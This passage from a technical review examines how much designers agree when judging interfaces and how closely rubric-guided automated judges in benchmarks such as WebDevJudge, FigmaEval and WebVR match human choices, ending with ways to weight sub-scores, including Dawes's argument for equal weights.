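In the usability study, Gao and colleagues also made deliberately worse versions of some sites, for example by hiding important elements or removing feedback. Three of them inspected a sample of these without knowing which versions had the added faults. For 75% of the sites, all three said that the faulty version was less usable. If each gave a yes-or-no answer, pairs of them agreed at least 83% of the time on average, whereas an alpha of 0.308 corresponds to about 65%. The three knew what kinds of fault to look for, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but bigger differences between sites are an obvious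 reason for the higher one.

Measured agreement also depends on how the rating scale is treated. The raters in DesignPref chose between four options, from "A much better" to "B much better". Alpha for their 12,000 answers is 0.248 when only the choice of screen counts. In the later paper, Peng and colleagues report an alpha of 0.104 for the same answers when the four options are treated as unrelated categories, and 0.265 when they are treated as ordered. The 0.104 is so low partly because one designer chose a "much better" option for 0.17% of pairs and another for 94%.

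Finally, the same level of agreement produces different coefficients depending on whether raters give scores or make choices. If scores follow a bell curve and have no ties, two raters with a single-rating reliability of *r* will prefer the same page from a random pair with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. The table uses this formula for the scores. For usability, it assumes that raters chose the left and right sites equally often.

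| Source | Judgment | Published coefficient | Two raters prefer the same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Layout, scored 1–5 | α = 0.431 | About 64% |
| Deng and colleagues | Color, scored 1–5 | α = 0.328 | About 61% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Overall preference, ranked | τ = 0.159 and 0.163 | 58% |
| Peng and colleagues | Overall preference, two-way choice | α = 0.248 | 62% |
| Gao and colleagues | Usability, two-way choice | α = 0.308 | About 65% |

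The average alpha in AUV-Bench, 0.368, is about one and a half times the alpha in DesignPref, but both correspond to agreement on about 62% of pairs. Scoring named criteria therefore has no visible advantage over choosing the better screen. Converting alpha to agreement on pairs removes the difference in task but not the differences in designs and raters, so the last column can't be used to rank the studies either.

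### Which of the six criteria have evidence

Comparing criteria within a study is safer than comparing them between studies, because the raters and the scale stay the same. Designers agreed least about color in both AUV-Bench and TASTE, although the two studies used different designers, materials and agreement coefficients. This is reasonable evidence that designers disagree more about color than about most other visual criteria. Agreement on typography was also in the lower half in AUV-Bench, and agreement on typographic craft was second lowest in TASTE.

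In AUV-Bench, designers agreed most on layout. TASTE has no criterion for the general quality of a layout, only one for whether it matches the brief. Only TASTE reports agreement on hierarchy separately, with a tau of 0.128. AUV-Bench counts the hierarchy of information toward layout and the hierarchy of text toward typography. A designer who thinks that the orange button on the repair-shop page gets lost among other elements would probably lower the layout score, but could reasonably lower the color score instead. Overlaps like this can reduce agreement on single criteria even when two designers notice the same fault.

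None of the four datasets measures agreement on responsiveness. The designers in AUV-Bench rated screenshots, those in DesignPref saw only mobile screens, and the images in TASTE can't adapt to window size. In the usability study, raters could enlarge a site to fill the browser window, but they gave only one answer about overall usability. Functionality contributed to that answer, so it has no separate agreement figure either.

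Designers might agree more on responsiveness than on color, since anyone who narrows the window can see that a headline is cut off. They could still disagree about severity, as the designers in TASTE did when they marked departures from the brief. If the repair shop's price list needs a little sideways scrolling on a small phone, one designer may call it a minor fault while another calls the page broken. To measure this, several designers would need to test the same pages at the same widths.

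### What designers disagree about

The written explanations in DesignPref give the best account of the reasons. Peng and colleagues picked the 106 pairs on which the designers had split almost evenly, and 13 of the 20 designers explained their choices. GPT-5 then summarized the trade-off in each pair and grouped similar ones. Four differences recurred, and all of them could arise over the repair-shop page:

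- **Density.** Some designers like a calm screen with a few options, while others want more information in view. One would list three common repairs and the other the full price list.
- **Style and tone.** To some designers, light, neutral colors look clear and trustworthy. Others find dark or saturated colors more premium or expressive.
- **Imagery.** A large photograph of the workshop adds warmth for one designer and distracts another from the booking form.
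- **Prominence of the main action.** One designer wants a single orange button and little else. Another finds such a page underpowered and wants to see links for prices, opening hours and bicycle sales.

A list of criteria doesn't remove these disagreements. Both sides in the last example care about hierarchy, but they disagree about what good hierarchy is. Peng and colleagues say in the later paper that designers use the same concepts but define, rank and apply them differently. A rubric that required one dominant action would make the two sides agree only by having some raters set aside their own view, as the detailed hate-speech guidelines did.

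The explanations are limited because designers wrote them after choosing, and some could say only that one screen looked nicer. A language model produced the four themes by grouping pairs selected for disagreement, so the themes show what designers disagree about in close cases, not how common each difference is.

Low agreement can come from careless choices as well as different tastes, but Peng and colleagues found better evidence that tastes differ. A model trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's other choices better than a model trained on 20 times as many choices from the whole group. If designers differed only by random error, the larger dataset should have worked at least as well, so at least some of the disagreement comes from stable personal preferences.

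It is unclear how much of the disagreement between raters reflects stable personal taste. In the later paper, Peng and colleagues used a model to predict a rater's choices from those of the other 19. It was right 61.1% of the time with no data on the new rater, and 62.1% with eight of that person's choices. Almost everything it could predict therefore came from preferences that raters share, though eight choices may be too few to reveal a person's taste.

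In the same paper's test with 12 new people, different methods selected screens for each person from a common pool. The preference model's selections won 60% of their comparisons, while those of a general AI model that had read the person's written description of their tastes won 51%. The preference model could also draw on the earlier raters' choices. The test didn't include a version with only those choices, so general preferences, rather than personal taste, may explain most of the advantage.

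People's written descriptions of their tastes also predicted their choices poorly. Some who said they liked minimal interfaces picked denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier. A fixed rule about density would therefore misrepresent even one person's preferences across screens.

To test whether designers fall into camps, Zhu and colleagues looked for cycles in the majority vote, where a panel prefers image A to B, B to C, and C to A. Five people ranking four images at random would produce a cycle on 21% of briefs. The nine observed rates ranged from 6% to 15%, and four were significantly below chance. They conclude that designers share a weak common order, with individual variation around it, and that the data rule out camps with opposing tastes.

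Checking for cycles can't rule out two camps of designers. Suppose three designers always prefer calm posters and two always prefer lively ones. If the members of each camp agree among themselves, the three win every vote, so no cycle appears even though the panel is divided. A low rate of cycles is evidence against three or more camps of similar size, but a dispute between calm and lively or sparse and dense would more naturally produce two.

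Each panel included one designer whose ratings differed from the others'. In the style panel, the same designer was in the pair with the lowest agreement on all five judgments. In the content panel, one designer was in that pair on three of four. Zhu and colleagues advise against excluding such designers and suggest giving them less weight in training or collecting a second round of annotations. A second round would be the better choice if the same designers judged the same images again, because it would also serve as a retest.

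## Automated judges with rubrics, tested against human preference

Disagreement among designers limits how closely an automated judge can match their choices, as it does with AUV-Bench's scores. In DesignPref, two designers chose the same screen in 62.4% of pairs. If the same share *p* of designers prefers the more popular screen in every pair, two designers agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 0.624 when *p* is about 0.75. A judge that always picked the more popular screen would then match a single designer on about 75% of pairs, and on fewer if the share varied from pair to pair.

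Giving an automated judge criteria can bring its judgments closer to human preference. In tests on web pages, criteria helped much more when the judge scored one page at a time than when it compared two side by side.

### What the judge has to go on

An automated judge is usually a general language or vision-language model prompted with the brief, some record of the page, and instructions for answering. The record can be source code, screenshots, or a log or video of someone using the page. For the repair shop, the code shows that the booking form is supposed to send a message and a screenshot shows what the form looks like, but someone has to use the page to find out whether a booking goes through.

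In WebDevJudge, Li and colleagues varied whether the judge saw screenshots, code or both. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, compared pairs of pages and matched the human label on 60.6% of pairs from screenshots alone, 69.6% from code alone and 70.3% from both. Agreement also fell more for the other four vision-language models when the code was removed than when the screenshots were. This result probably depends on the dataset, because Li and colleagues kept only requests that called for a lot of interaction. A screenshot of a game's opening screen shows little about whether the game works, whereas a screenshot of a landing page shows most of what a designer would judge.

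Li and colleagues also had UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained to operate software by clicking and typing, work through the checklist tree on each live page. It matched the human label on 60.6% of pairs, about the same as the 60.9% for GPT-4.1, which used the code and a screenshot to score each page separately.

To find out why, they wrote 502 small tests, such as clicking a tab and checking that the right list appears, and checked by hand which ones the pages could pass. GPT-4.1, reading only the code, recognized 90.0% of the working features, but 28% of the features it passed didn't work. For UI-TARS that figure was lower, at 18%, but it recognized only 70.3% of the working features. Each was right on 75.1% of the tests. A judge that reads code may pass a booking form that looks correct but doesn't work, while a judge that clicks may fail a working form because it couldn't find the button.

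Li and colleagues combined the two methods by passing an interactive item if either judge passed it, which raised GPT-4.1's agreement slightly, from 65.0% to 66.2%. This rule can't correct false passes, which are the main weakness of judging by reading code. Requiring both judges to pass an item would remove more false passes but would also fail more working features.

Other benchmarks record what happens during use. *Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark, ArtifactsBench, that takes three screenshots around a scripted interaction and has a vision-language model score them against a detailed checklist. In Cookie-Bench's own system, an AI agent explores the page freely while software records video, sound and screenshots, and a judge model scores the page after the session ends.

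Yang and colleagues tested this system on 132 requests. Four AI models each produced a page for every request, and people ranked the four pages. Using source code alone, the system matched the human order on 53.8% of page pairs. Adding one screenshot raised this to 56.7%, and the full system, which records a session, reached 61.6%. A version that scored the page step by step during the session matched only 40.6%. They argue that early verdicts bias later ones, which is plausible, but a rate so far below 50% suggests that ties also lowered the figure.

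### One page at a time or two side by side

WebDevJudge gives the clearest comparison of formats. Li and colleagues wrote three kinds of instructions:

- **Direct:** the judge names the better page or calls a tie, with no criteria.
- **Likert:** the judge scores each page from 1 to 5 on 13 criteria covering functionality, interface quality, code quality and interactivity, and the totals decide the winner.
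- **Rubric:** the judge works through the checklist tree for the request. It marks items pass or fail when it has one page, and says which page is better on each item when it has two. The static branch counts three times as much as the intention branch, and the dynamic branch counts twice as much.

In side-by-side comparisons, the 13 criteria made almost no difference. Agreement rose from 70.0% to 70.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 68.7% to 70.3% for GPT-4.1, and from 66.7% to 67.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

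Li and colleagues also compared the 13 criteria with the checklist trees, testing eight models in all four conditions. The table gives their results for the 545 pairs with a human-labeled winner.

| Judge | 13 criteria, one page at a time | Checklist, one page at a time | 13 criteria, side by side | Checklist, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.7% | 74.5% | 83.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 75.1% | 78.9% | 83.3% |
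| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.4% | 73.4% | 76.3% | 79.6% |
| Mean of eight models | 64.4% | 74.1% | 79.0% | 79.4% |

The checklist raised agreement by almost ten points when the judge scored one page at a time, but it raised average agreement by less than half a point when the judge compared two pages side by side. This is probably because the checklist's pass/fail items and a second page solve the same problem. A judge scoring one page on a five-point scale has to decide what a 4 looks like, as a human rater does. A second page gives the judge something to compare against, and a pass/fail item removes most of the scale.

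Ties may account for some of the ten points. Two pages can easily get the same total on 13 whole-number scores. A tie always counts as an error in this table because people had named a winner. A weighted checklist of about 30 items produces fewer ties.

The test also favors the checklists, because the human annotators had used the same trees when they labeled the pairs. A judge would probably gain less from a checklist that the annotators had never seen. Even with this advantage, the trees brought no clear gain in side-by-side comparisons.

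Criteria did not eliminate the models' sensitivity to page order either. When Li and colleagues swapped the two pages, GPT-4.1 kept its verdict on 83.3% of pairs without criteria and 85.2% with the 13 criteria. Most of its inconsistent verdicts favored whichever page came second. Asking twice and recording a tie when the answers differed did not help, since agreement was 68.8% without criteria and 68.3% with them.

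A checklist can also introduce mistakes. One tree called for a row of stars for rating "Demonstration", but the page labeled that row "Presentation". The human annotators accepted it as equivalent. Both a language model and UI-TARS rejected it, although their instructions were to accept features that served the same purpose.

No judge came close to the 84.6% that Li and colleagues report for people on the full set of pairs. But all the judges date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them, so the measured gap is out of date. The difference between the two formats may have changed too.

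### Rubrics for copying a page

Criteria raised agreement most in a benchmark where each task had something close to a right answer. In *WebVR*, Dai, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a screen recording of a web page, along with its images, and asked for code to recreate the page. Each of the 175 pages has its own checklist of 32 to 248 visible properties, such as whether an element is present, where it sits and how it reacts to the pointer. The score is the share of items the copy passes.

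The researchers derived these checklists from written descriptions of the pages, then removed every item that the original page failed, so a perfect copy can get full marks.

To test the judges, Dai and colleagues showed five interface experts 50 pairs of copies and asked which copy in each pair was closer to the original. They then compared the experts' consensus with the verdicts of three judge models. The table shows the three models' average agreement with that consensus.

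| Evidence | Without the checklist | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 59.3% | 76.7% |
| Video of the copy in use | 66.7% | 79.3% |
| Code and video | 64.0% | 86.7% |

Agreement rose in all nine combinations of judge and evidence, by 6 to 28 points. With only 50 pairs, each judge's percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points, but chance is unlikely to explain gains in all nine. The 96% agreement in the paper's abstract comes from one judge, Kimi-K2.5, with both kinds of evidence. That judge reached 76% without the checklist.

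The checklist may have given the judge information about the original page as well as criteria for judging the copy. In the formal description of the test, the judge received the copy's code, its video or both, while the experts also watched the original recording. If the judge never received that recording, the checklist was its only description of the page the model was supposed to copy, and without it the judge had nothing to compare the copy with. A fairer test would give the judge the original recording both with and without the checklist.

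The result therefore doesn't apply to a brief like "make a landing page for a bicycle repair shop", where there is no original and two good pages can differ in every item on such a list.

Dai and colleagues also found that judges without the checklist gave higher scores that lay closer together, so good and bad copies were hard to tell apart. With the checklist, Kimi-K2.5's overall scores across three runs on the same pages had a standard deviation of only 0.48 points out of 100. This shows that its scores are consistent, but not that they are correct. Kimi-K2.5 also wrote the first descriptions of the web pages behind the benchmark, judged the main ranking, and finished first in it with 79.14 points, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 78.49. A slight bias toward its own work could easily produce a lead that small.

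### From one score to 22 criteria

FigmaEval is a better test of open design briefs because its AI agents had no layout to copy. Huang and colleagues used three judge models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each judge received the brief, every screenshot in order and a summary of the file's layers. It then gave each of the 22 criteria a whole-number score, with a short piece of evidence. Each judge did this three times, and the final score is the average of the nine totals.

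Nine criteria have scores from 0 to 3 and the other thirteen from 0 to 2. On the criterion for the emphasis of actions, for example, a design gets 3 if the main action clearly stands out and 2 if the emphasis is uneven but people can still identify the main action. It gets 1 if the main action is too weak or other actions compete with it, and 0 if a wrong or destructive action looks like the default. A repair-shop page with an orange "Book a repair" button beside an equally bright "Cancel booking" button would probably get 1.

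Huang and colleagues then had the same judges score the same designs with less guidance, and compared each set of scores with the same set of designers' choices.

| Instructions to the judges | Agreement on single pairs of designs | Kendall's tau for the eleven models |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 65.6% | 0.600 |
| Six dimensions, without detailed criteria | 71.2% | 0.733 |
| 22 criteria with described levels | 76.58% | 0.764 |

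This is the best evidence that criteria help automated judges assess open-ended interface design. Naming six dimensions raised agreement on single pairs by 5.6 points, and the detailed criteria raised it by another 5.4. The second step added both narrower criteria and written levels, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The result is consistent with WebDevJudge's, because the FigmaEval judges scored each design separately. Nobody has shown that the 22 criteria would help the same judges compare two designs side by side.

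Chance is unlikely to explain the gains. The published win rates are all multiples of 1/432, which suggests that each model appeared in 216 comparisons, or 432 if there were no ties. With 216 comparisons per model, the designers would have voted about 1,200 times in total, and each percentage would have a margin of error of two or three points.

Ties may again have contributed. A tied score counts as agreement only if the designer also called a tie. If the judges gave their overall scores in whole numbers on a short scale, two designs would tie more often than on a total out of 53.

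Huang and colleagues also asked the designers to consider, when choosing, whether the design met the requirements, how it organized information, how it looked and how usable it was. The rubric includes many of the same criteria and is based partly on faults that professional designers had found in the agents' work. Designers without these instructions might have agreed with the rubric less.

The 76.58% is higher than the 75% ceiling for DesignPref, but this doesn't mean that the judges outperformed designers. Many pairs were easy because the eleven models' win rates ranged from 14% to 78%. Huang and colleagues don't report how often two designers agreed on the same pair, so it's unknown how much the judges could still improve.

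Two of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were also among the eleven rated models. Opus ranked first and Sol fourth by both rubric score and designers' choices, so self-judging had no visible effect on their ranks. It could still have raised their scores, though Opus led GPT-6 Astra by only one percentage point on the rubric, compared with almost ten points in win rate among designers.

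Huang and colleagues also tested the rubric without relying on judges' scores. They damaged finished screens with 20 kinds of fault taken from the rubric, such as faint text and uneven spacing. They then recorded Claude Opus 5 repairing the screens and trained a small Qwen model on the recordings. On new tasks, designers preferred the trained model's work to the original Qwen model's in 90 of 100 comparisons and preferred the original's in 2. The faults in the rubric evidently matter to designers, although the trained model may also have learned general skills unrelated to the rubric.

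### Why model rankings agree better than single choices

The middle of the FigmaEval ranking differed between rubric scores and designers' choices. Fable 5.1 was fifth by rubric score but tied for eighth by designers' choices, and Qwen 3.8 Max was ninth by rubric score but sixth by designers' choices.

| Model | Place by rubric score | Place by designers' choices | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5 | Joint 8 | 46.8% |
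| Kimi K3 | 6 | 5 | 49.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 7 | Joint 8 | 46.8% |
| SenseNova 6.8 Flash | 8 | 7 | 47.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 9 | 6 | 48.8% |

The rubric and the designers ranked six pairs of models in opposite orders, all of them among these five. The tau of 0.764 therefore combines perfect agreement about large differences with poor agreement about small ones.

The disagreement in the middle of the ranking may come from chance variation in the designers' votes rather than from the rubric. Each win rate has a margin of error of roughly five to seven points, which is larger than the gaps between the five models. If the designers voted again, their ranking of these models would probably change.

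A high tau also shows little about single designs. Huang and colleagues derived ratings from the designers' votes, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts those ratings into a win probability for each pair of models. Claude Opus 5.5 should beat Gemini 3.5 Flash 95% of the time, but Kimi K3 should beat Fable 5.1 only 53% of the time. Averaged over all 55 pairs, the higher-rated model should win about 69% of the time.

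Suppose a judge ignored the designs and always chose the work of the higher-rated model. It would reproduce the designers' ranking of the models perfectly but match only about 69% of their individual choices, assuming that every pair of models met equally often and ties were rare. A judge giving one overall score does worse than this, at 65.6%. Judges using the 22 criteria do seven or eight points better, so they do pick up differences between individual designs. The comparison is a little unfair to the real judges, because the hypothetical judge uses ratings calculated from the same votes.

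Rankings can be much more accurate than single verdicts because they average over many tasks. Suppose a judge picks the better of two models' designs on 60% of tasks, and its mistakes on different tasks are unrelated. It would then favor the better model on more than half of FigmaEval's 84 tasks about 96% of the time.

Averaging across tasks cancels out a judge's mistakes only if they are unrelated. If a judge overrates crowded pages, a model that makes every page crowded will gain on all 84 tasks.

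The acceptable level of error therefore depends on how the judge is used. A judge that is often wrong about single designs can still be good enough for a benchmark that ranks models, but not for a designer choosing between two drafts of the repair-shop page or a developer using its verdicts on single designs to train a generator.

### Criteria for people but not for the judge

Unlike FigmaEval, Yang and colleagues' judge gives each page one overall score for functionality and another for aesthetics, without a checklist. They argue that a checklist gives every item equal weight, whereas a good reviewer considers how serious each fault is. A booking form that loses the customer's details should lower the score of the repair shop's page more than a misaligned icon does.

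The human raters, however, used 16 yes-or-no items, written so that different people would answer consistently. The items were the same for every request and gave each page two scores out of eight, one for functionality and one for aesthetics. For an overall result, the raters ranked the four pages for each request, because a pilot study had shown that people found it easier to say which page was better than to give absolute scores.

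| What people judged | How they judged it | Match with the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Items marked yes or no | 52.9% |
| Aesthetics | Items marked yes or no | 54.6% |
| Overall quality | Ranking of four pages | 61.6% |

Ties make the first two figures, which look close to guessing, hard to interpret. People's scores out of eight often tie, while the judge's finer scores rarely do, and a pair counts as a match only if both call a tie or both pick the same winner. If people's scores tied on a fifth of pairs, a judge that never called a tie could match them on at most 80% of pairs, even if it agreed with them on all the others. A ranking produces fewer ties, so the table doesn't show that the judge is better at assessing the whole page than its parts.

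The study doesn't show that overall scoring is better than a checklist, because Yang and colleagues never had the judge use a checklist. They could test their argument by having the same judge mark the 16 items from the same recordings, then comparing its checklist scores and overall scores with the human rankings.

### Which changes to a rubric help

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave two automated judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, either the original rubrics or edited versions. The human scores came from the original rubrics. The judges scored school essays and AI systems' answers to written instructions, so the results may not hold for interfaces.

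The table shows Kendall's tau between human and automated scores on one set of argumentative essays. The judge scored each criterion in a separate request with both the original and the edited rubrics. The edited rubrics for separate criteria added only background information and three examples (a good, a middling and a poor one).

| Criterion | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, edited | Llama, original | Llama, edited |
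|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Organization | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
| Word choice | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.459 | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| Conventions | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.491 | 0.487 |

The edits brought GPT-4o closer to the human scores on all five criteria, but Llama came no closer on any, and its agreement with the human scores fell significantly on three. Developers who improve a design rubric by testing it on one judge should therefore test it again when they change the judge.

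Huynh and colleagues conclude that, across both kinds of material, representative examples and background information tended to raise agreement, while more complex rubrics tended to lower it. They define complexity as how many things the judge has to consider at once and how much ambiguity it has to resolve. A long rubric with clear items can therefore be simpler than a short one, which may be why 22 detailed criteria worked better than six broad dimensions in FigmaEval.

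Automated judges also agreed more with people where people agreed more with each other. If this holds for interfaces, a judge will tend to appear more accurate on layout than on color, because designers in AUV-Bench agreed more about layout. The difference would come at least partly from disagreement in the human labels.

The results also depend on how researchers combine the separate scores. Huynh and colleagues counted one essay as better than another only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. They chose this strict rule because the overall and separate rubrics covered somewhat different qualities and they had no good basis for weighting the criteria. They treat the resulting agreement as a lower bound. Under the same rule, a repair-shop page that scores higher on layout, typography, hierarchy, responsiveness and functionality but slightly lower on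 color would not count as better. It would count as better if the scores were added up, but adding them assumes that a point for color is worth as much as a point for functionality.

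## How to weight the sub-scores

Researchers can add up the sub-scores, give some criteria more weight, set a minimum score for others, or have the judge start from an overall impression. The choice matters most when two designs are close in quality. Equal weights are a better default than they seem, although they let a high score for appearance offset a low score for function.

### Five rules

Suppose the repair shop has two candidate pages. Page A has the earlier scores of 4 for layout, 3 for typography, 4 for color, 2 for hierarchy, 3 for responsiveness and 5 for functionality. Page B looks better and scores 5, 4, 5, 4 and 4 on the first five criteria, but its booking form loses every request, so it gets 1 for functionality. In the formulas below, *S* is the composite score, *x*ᵢ is the score on criterion *i*, *w*ᵢ is that criterion's weight and *m* is the number of criteria.

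Equal weights give the average:

*S* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₘ) / *m*

Page B wins by 3.83 to 3.50, even though nobody can book a repair on it.

Experts can set the weights instead, usually so that they add up to 1:

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ

If functionality gets 30%, hierarchy 20%, layout and responsiveness 15% each, and typography and color 10% each, page A wins 3.65 to 3.35. *WebCoderBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated web apps, took its weights from a survey run with an industrial partner, and notes that earlier benchmarks used equal weights or rules of thumb. Often a dimension's weight depends on how many points it can earn. In FigmaEval, information organization carries 15 of the 53 points because it has five criteria worth up to three points each. Under such a scheme, splitting a dimension into more criteria raises its weight, even if nobody intended it.

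A third option is to fit the weights to people's overall choices. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) writes the Bradley–Terry model with each item's strength as *e* to the power β. If β is a weighted sum of a page's sub-scores, the model becomes a logistic regression on the score differences between two pages:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*w*₁(*x*₁ᴮ − *x*₁ᴬ) + … + *w*ₘ(*x*ₘᴮ − *x*ₘᴬ)]))

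A program searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose it finds 0.5 for layout, 0.2 for typography, 0.3 for color, 0.4 for hierarchy, 0.1 for responsiveness and 0.3 for functionality. The bracket comes to 0.7, so people should prefer page B 67% of the time. Weights like these could easily come from raters who saw only screenshots. The method needs overall choices as well as sub-scores, and the choices may be the cleaner data. *UI-Bench* (2025), which ranks AI design tools, collected only designers' choices between two sites because designers interpret absolute scales differently.

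A minimum threshold stops good scores elsewhere from making up for a serious failure:

*S* = weighted sum if functionality ≥ 3, otherwise 0

Page B now gets 0. Huang and colleagues told FigmaEval's judges to apply this kind of gate by setting the total to 0 if a design has fundamentally broken down, for example because overlapping elements make its main content unrecognizable. Weak visual appeal or a missing secondary page is not enough to fail a design.

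The fifth rule starts from an overall score. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *WebCraftBench*, use it to score the aesthetics and usability of AI-generated web apps:

*S* = *b* + *a*₁ + … + *a*₇, limited to the range 0 to 5

One model lists an app's strengths and another lists its defects. A final judge checks both lists against the evidence, chooses the base score *b* from its overall impression, and adds a positive or negative adjustment for each of seven aspects. It does this five times. The system drops the highest and lowest results, averages the other three and multiplies by 20. For example, a judge might give page B a base of 4 and take off 1.5 for the booking form, which leaves 2.5.

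The base-score rule has no fixed weights, which makes it flexible but hard to check. A judge whose base score already reflects the crowded price list may deduct for it again under layout. Liu and colleagues found that scores were lower on average and more spread out with the lists of strengths and defects than with a single round of judging. Both versions used a base score with adjustments, so the comparison doesn't test the rule against a weighted sum.

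### Why the stated weight can mislead

A criterion can't affect a ranking if every design gets the same score on it, however large its weight. Its real influence, or effective weight, is its share of the variance in the composite:

effective weight of *i* = *w*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ / *s*

where *s*ᵢ is the standard deviation of the scores on criterion *i*, *r*ᵢ is their correlation with the composite, and *s* is the standard deviation of the composite. The effective weights of all the criteria add up to 1.

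FigmaEval's published averages for eleven models show how far stated and effective weights can differ.

| Dimension | Share of points | Standard deviation across models | Correlation with total | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User experience | 15% | 6.9 | 0.97 | 18% |
| Information organization | 28% | 3.1 | 0.99 | 15% |
| Layout quality | 23% | 10.2 | 0.98 | 40% |
| Consistency | 8% | 3.6 | 0.96 | 5% |
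| Visual presentation | 19% | 5.1 | 0.99 | 17% |
| Deliverable quality | 8% | 7.4 | 0.49 | 5% |

Information organization has the most points, but layout has well over twice its influence because the models' layout scores range from 55% to 88%. Deliverable quality, which covers the naming and structure of layers in the Figma file, has the second-largest spread but little influence, because it has few points and doesn't correlate with the other dimensions.

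To make the stated weights match the effective ones, a developer can first standardize each criterion's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Liu and colleagues did this before combining aesthetics, usability and requirement alignment (whether the app does what the user asked) at equal weight. Among the average scores of their 17 models, the gap between highest and lowest was 26.8 points for aesthetics but only 7.1 to 10.4 points for the three parts of alignment. Averaging the raw scores would have given aesthetics an effective weight of about 48% and alignment about 14%. After standardizing, each has about 32%.

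Standardizing the sub-scores changes the ranking mainly at the bottom. MiniMax-M3, which has a nearly average score for looks and by far the worst for alignment, would rank 15th on raw scores but ranks last on standardized ones.

The spread of raw scores can also depend on the judge. When Liu and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the range for aesthetics grew to 44.2 points on the same apps, so the change would also have altered the weights in a raw average. When scores were standardized, 130 of the 136 pairs of models kept the same order under both judges.

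Standardizing can magnify small differences and noise if the models are almost equal on a criterion. Most models met about 94% of the content requirements, so a difference of 1.8 points there counts as one standard deviation, the same as 6.9 points of aesthetics. Standardized scores also depend on which models are in the pool. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using fixed reference averages and standard deviations. If a rubric clearly defines its levels, a wide spread in layout scores may mean that the designs differ most in layout, in which case layout should have more influence on the ranking.

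### Reweighting FigmaEval

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rank first and second in FigmaEval, one point apart. Their order depends on the weight given to deliverable quality, because Opus scores 86.42% on it and Astra scores 69.94%.

| Weights | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kendall's tau with designers' ranking of all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published points | 86.70 | 85.70 | 0.76 |
| Deliverable quality left out | 86.72 | 86.98 | 0.69 |
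| Six dimensions weighted equally | 87.53 | 84.91 | 0.80 |

Astra leads by about a quarter of a point when deliverable quality is left out. Weighting all six dimensions equally raises deliverable quality from 8% to 17% of the total, and Opus then leads by 2.6 points. If the other five dimensions keep their relative weights, Opus leads whenever deliverable quality makes up more than about 1.6% of the total.

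Whether to include deliverable quality depends on who will use the score. A team that has to edit the file needs sensible layer names, but the repair shop's customers never see them. The designers in FigmaEval could open the editable files, so their preference for Opus doesn't show that its screens alone were better.

Most of the ranking is much less sensitive to the weights. Opus beats nine of the other ten models on all six dimensions, so no set of positive weights could put any of those nine first. This check is useful before any argument about weights because it shows which places in the ranking the weights can change.

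The equal weights also match the designers' ranking slightly better than the published weights do, but the difference in tau is small and a little misleading. The equal weights correct the order of two pairs of models whose win rates are within about two percentage points of each other. But they also put Gemini 3.5 Flash above DeepSeek V4 Flash, although designers chose DeepSeek's work nearly twice as often. With either set of weights, the total scores correlate with the win rates at 0.97.

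### Dawes's case for equal weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known argument for simple weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which compared several ways of predicting an outcome from a set of scores. In one, judges combined the scores in their heads. The others used a formula fitted to the judges' predictions, equal weights, or a regression fitted to actual outcomes and tested on new cases. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcome.

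| What they predicted | Judges | Formula fitted to judges | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | Not given |

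Formulas with equal weights predicted more accurately than the judges every time. They also beat formulas fitted to the judges' predictions, which suggests that the judges' weights were no better than equal ones. Formulas with random positive weights did about as well as the fitted ones. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look for and scoring it, but bad at combining the scores.

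The evidence against regression is weaker than the table suggests, because the two rows on grades concern the same 90 students. Equal weights therefore did better on two of three independent datasets. Regression did better on the largest, which had 861 patients with 11 scores each. According to Dawes, fitted weights need roughly 15 to 20 observations per score before they reliably do better than equal weights on new cases. That would be 90 to 120 observations for the six criteria on the repair-shop page, and 330 to 440 for FigmaEval's 22. These are probably minimums for design comparisons, since a choice between two pages gives less information than a numerical outcome.

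Equal weights do well because moderate changes in weights barely change the result. For example, if two standardized scores correlate at *r*, a composite that counts the first twice and one that counts the second twice correlate at (4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 4*r*). The correlation between the composites is 0.80 when the scores are uncorrelated and 0.96 when *r* is 0.7, but only 0.50 when *r* is −0.5.

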